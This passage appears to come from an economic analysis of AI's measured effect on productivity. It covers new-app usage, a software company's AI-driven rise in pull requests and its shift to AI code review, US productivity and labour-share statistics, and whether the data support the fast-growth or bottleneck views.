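Demirer and colleagues then looked for the extra software in four marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps did not get even a modest number of users.

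The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between the two. A third possibility is that people have limited time for apps, so a good new app mostly takes users from an old one, and total use stays flat even though its users are better off. Demirer and colleagues found little sign of this benefit. It should have produced many small apps with loyal users, but they found many with almost no users. Something similar has happened to books. They cite research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

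### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

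Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounted for only part of that rise. When He and colleagues compared each developer in the same month with coworkers whose use of AI had not changed, the gain fell to 1.46 times. About 12 per cent came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

Even 1.46 may be too high, because higher productivity may lead developers to use AI more, as well as the other way round. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, but neither is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they treat the surge of early 2026 as an effect of the time period rather than of AI use.

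The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers fixed more bugs and added more features, but nobody measured whether the features were useful or increased the company's sales.

The rise in code made review the bottleneck. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI review the code.

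| Share of pull requests that received | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company reorganised a central part of its work within months, which is good evidence against treating today's bottlenecks as fixed. In Frey's terms, it reduced its verification tax by asking people to check less. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality did not collapse. But that measure can miss security holes and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, and the company may not learn the full consequences for years.

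AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects that the company had started since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, though the second figure is not statistically significant. Factories that switched to electricity also gained more in new buildings than in old ones. The newer projects also use more modern programming tools, which may explain part of the difference.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request, which is little compared with an engineer's salary, so money was not an obstacle. The company sold software, paid for unlimited use and had managers who were keen on AI. Few companies have such good conditions, and He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound.

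### Profits and adoption in other companies

Other companies use AI less intensively. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

Flat profits are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. If all the firms in an industry cut their costs with AI and compete on price, customers receive the benefit and no firm reports higher profits. Managers were also asked only whether there was any effect, so the share reporting one could stay at 37 per cent while the effects in those companies became much larger. Their answers are impressions, and few companies can easily separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed.

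Census Bureau surveys found that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, it would take almost five more years for half of firms to use it. Large firms adopt AI sooner, so the share of workers in firms that use it is probably higher. But the surveys count a firm as a user even if it only drafts an occasional email with a chatbot.

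The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, described "a large gap between exposure and actual use", Financial Express reported in October 2026. He said that companies use AI little in their core work, and that workplaces lag behind consumers in using it.

### American productivity and labour's share of income

US productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous decade. The table shows average yearly growth in private business outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

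| Period | Output per hour worked | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–07 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–19 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–25 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the better measure for detecting an effect of new technology. In 2025, when reasoning models came into wide use, TFP grew about half as fast as in 2024. More capital per hour worked added another 0.9 percentage points to growth in output per hour that year, and a more skilled workforce added 0.4.

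More recent figures cover only output per hour. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page. Output grew by 3.7 per cent while hours worked hardly changed, The Tribune (2026) reports. Output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. Its growth has averaged 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. An hour of work therefore produces almost 5 per cent more than it would have at the old rate, but much of that gain came before ChatGPT was widely known.

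Workers' share of what businesses produce fell to 53.0 per cent in the same quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. One would expect this if machines were replacing people, and Nordhaus listed a rising share for capital among his signs of an approaching singularity. But the share was above 60 per cent for most of the second half of the 20th century, and most of the fall happened before 2023. Labour cost per unit of output also rose by 2.4 per cent over the year, so labour's share fell only because businesses' selling prices rose faster.

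The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a quarterly estimate of total factor productivity (TFP) that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. Without this adjustment, TFP would rise if a shop's staff worked harder and served more customers, even though the shop's technology had not improved. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, TFP grew by 1.1 per cent before the adjustment and fell by 0.4 per cent after it, according to the bank's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

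The adjusted figure implies that American technology got slightly worse in a year when AI systems learned to solve research mathematics. This is hard to believe, and probably reflects the difficulty of measuring intensity of use. The series also dates from August, before the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. A revision of that size adds less than 0.2 percentage points to a full year's growth, so it would not turn the decline into strong growth.

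### Why the figures cannot yet isolate AI

Productivity growth sped up too early for better AI reasoning to have caused it. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* dates the stronger growth from late 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared and two years before the first reasoning models. Something other than AI must have started the acceleration, though AI may have helped to sustain it.

Quarterly figures also vary too much to show a small effect. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the next quarter's growth at 2.8 per cent (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026), then cut the estimate to 1.8 per cent within three weeks (Floor Daily, *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025*, 2026). This one-point revision is larger than the whole effect most economists expect from AI.

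Small gains in TFP growth take many years to detect. Suppose growth typically differs from its trend by one percentage point a year. Even if economists knew the old trend exactly, they would need about 16 years to detect a lasting gain of 0.5 points with the usual confidence, and 400 years to detect one of 0.1 points. They could detect a gain of 2 points after one year. With data from 2025 and 2026, economists can therefore rule out a very large effect so far, but they can't distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from one several times higher.

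The business cycle also makes it harder to isolate AI's effect on output. Firms hired few people in 2025 and 2026, so they may have worked their existing staff harder. Growth in output per hour has averaged 2.5 per cent a year since early 2023. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) attributes 1.3 percentage points of this to investment and harder use of workers and machines, nearly twice their contribution between 2005 and 2022, and 0.7 points to TFP, up from 0.5.

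Spending on data centres can raise productivity even if nobody uses AI productively. *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a note from the investment firm GSFM, attributes much of recent GDP growth to this spending, which adds to output but needs few workers. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, including $6 billion for imported machines. Statisticians subtract the imports, so the project adds $4 billion to GDP. If 8,000 people do the work in a year, each produces $500,000, which is far above the national average and so raises it.

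This explanation has limits too. Imports make the effect on GDP much smaller than the headline spending. The capital that businesses use grew by 2.7 per cent in 2025, according to a preliminary estimate that is less detailed than those for earlier years. That is about the same as in each of the previous four years, so the boom had not yet visibly changed the country's total stock of equipment. After the strong third quarter of 2025, Capital Economics argued that the benefits of AI already went well beyond investment in data centres, and pointed out that productivity was growing much faster in America than in other rich countries. But companies in those countries can rent the same AI models, so if AI explains the American lead, the reason must be investment or better use of the models rather than access to better reasoning.

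Errors in the data could hide a real gain or create a false one. If an AI subscription still costs $20 a month but the model becomes far more capable, measured output rises only if statisticians adjust for quality, which is difficult for a product that changes every few months. The J-curve, in which firms spend time on reorganisation that nobody records as investment, would also make productivity look too low for a while. Immigration could make it look too high. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) warns that the records used to correct employment figures omit unauthorised immigrants. If those records missed an additional 0.5 per cent of all hours worked in one year, productivity growth would look half a percentage point too high.

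Slow adoption limits how much AI could have raised GDP so far. Software, the industry that AI has changed most, makes up only about 2 per cent of GDP. If every developer in the country had raised final output by 30 per cent, the increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues found, GDP would be 0.6 per cent higher. Spread over two years, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, which could easily be hidden by normal variation in growth. The effect would be larger if the new programs made other industries more productive.

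Comparing industries avoids some of these problems, because a recession or a wave of immigration affects many industries at once. Li examined whether the industries that use AI most contributed more to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 than in 2006 to 2019. Professional services did, and its contribution rose more than any other industry's. Information, finance and education did not, although they are also among the heaviest users. This is the most direct national evidence available, and it suggests that AI had little effect on productivity growth up to the end of 2025. However, the output of banks and schools is hard to measure, and the period ends just as coding agents improved sharply.

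### What each side expected

Few people made precise predictions about 2025 and 2026, but people who emphasise bottlenecks expected large gains on individual tasks and small gains for the economy, and that is what happened. Frey wrote in May 2026 that AI would probably not match even the computer boom, when output per hour grew by about 3 per cent a year. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, AI hardly changes growth for decades.

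Those who expect fast growth mostly predicted that capabilities would soar first and output would follow. Amodei allowed for a delay of one to five years before very capable AI earned trillions, and Korinek and colleagues' most dramatic scenario reaches its high growth rate only in 2030. The forecast that came closest to being tested was Kevin Warsh's. Before he became chairman of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, he argued that an AI productivity boom would leave room for lower interest rates. Leading academics rejected this in a *Financial Times* poll, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*. By September 2026, Li reported that financial markets expected rates to rise, but higher energy and goods prices were partly responsible, so their expectation doesn't settle whether AI was raising productivity.

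Ordinary growth in these two years is therefore only weak evidence against the fast view. Suppose someone initially thought the two views equally likely, and that the chance of ordinary growth up to 2026 was 95 per cent under the slow view and 80 per cent under the fast one. Seeing ordinary growth should lower their confidence in the fast view from 50 to about 46 per cent, a much smaller change than rapid growth would have caused.

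Several observations fit both views.

| Observation | If bottlenecks will last | If fast growth is still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Code increased far more than releases | People limit the later stages | AI has only begun to take over the later stages |
| Use of new apps did not rise | People have enough apps | Useful new products take longer to find customers |
| TFP growth stayed modest | Better reasoning adds little by itself | Firms are still investing and reorganising |
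| Labour's share reached a record low | An old trend continued, and prices rose | Machines have started to replace workers |

The evidence from programming counts somewhat against the extreme versions of both views. Vastly more code has not led people to use more new software, which is hard to explain if reasoning alone soon creates value. But one company handed much of its code review to machines in less than a year, which challenges the view that organisations change only over decades.

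The computer boom of the 1990s also began with mixed signals. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that divides history into periods of high and low productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 per cent chance that the economy has entered a period of high growth based on output per hour, but 21 per cent based on total factor productivity. When the bank's economists gave the model only the data up to 1997, output per hour also produced the higher probability, and the boom turned out to be real.

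One precedent is weak evidence, because a failed investment boom could have produced the same pattern in its early years. A repeat of the 1990s would also fall short of explosive growth. According to Li, output per hour grew by 3.3 per cent a year between 1996 and 2004. Even with a growing workforce, that would leave economic growth far below 10 per cent a year, the bottom of Amodei's range.
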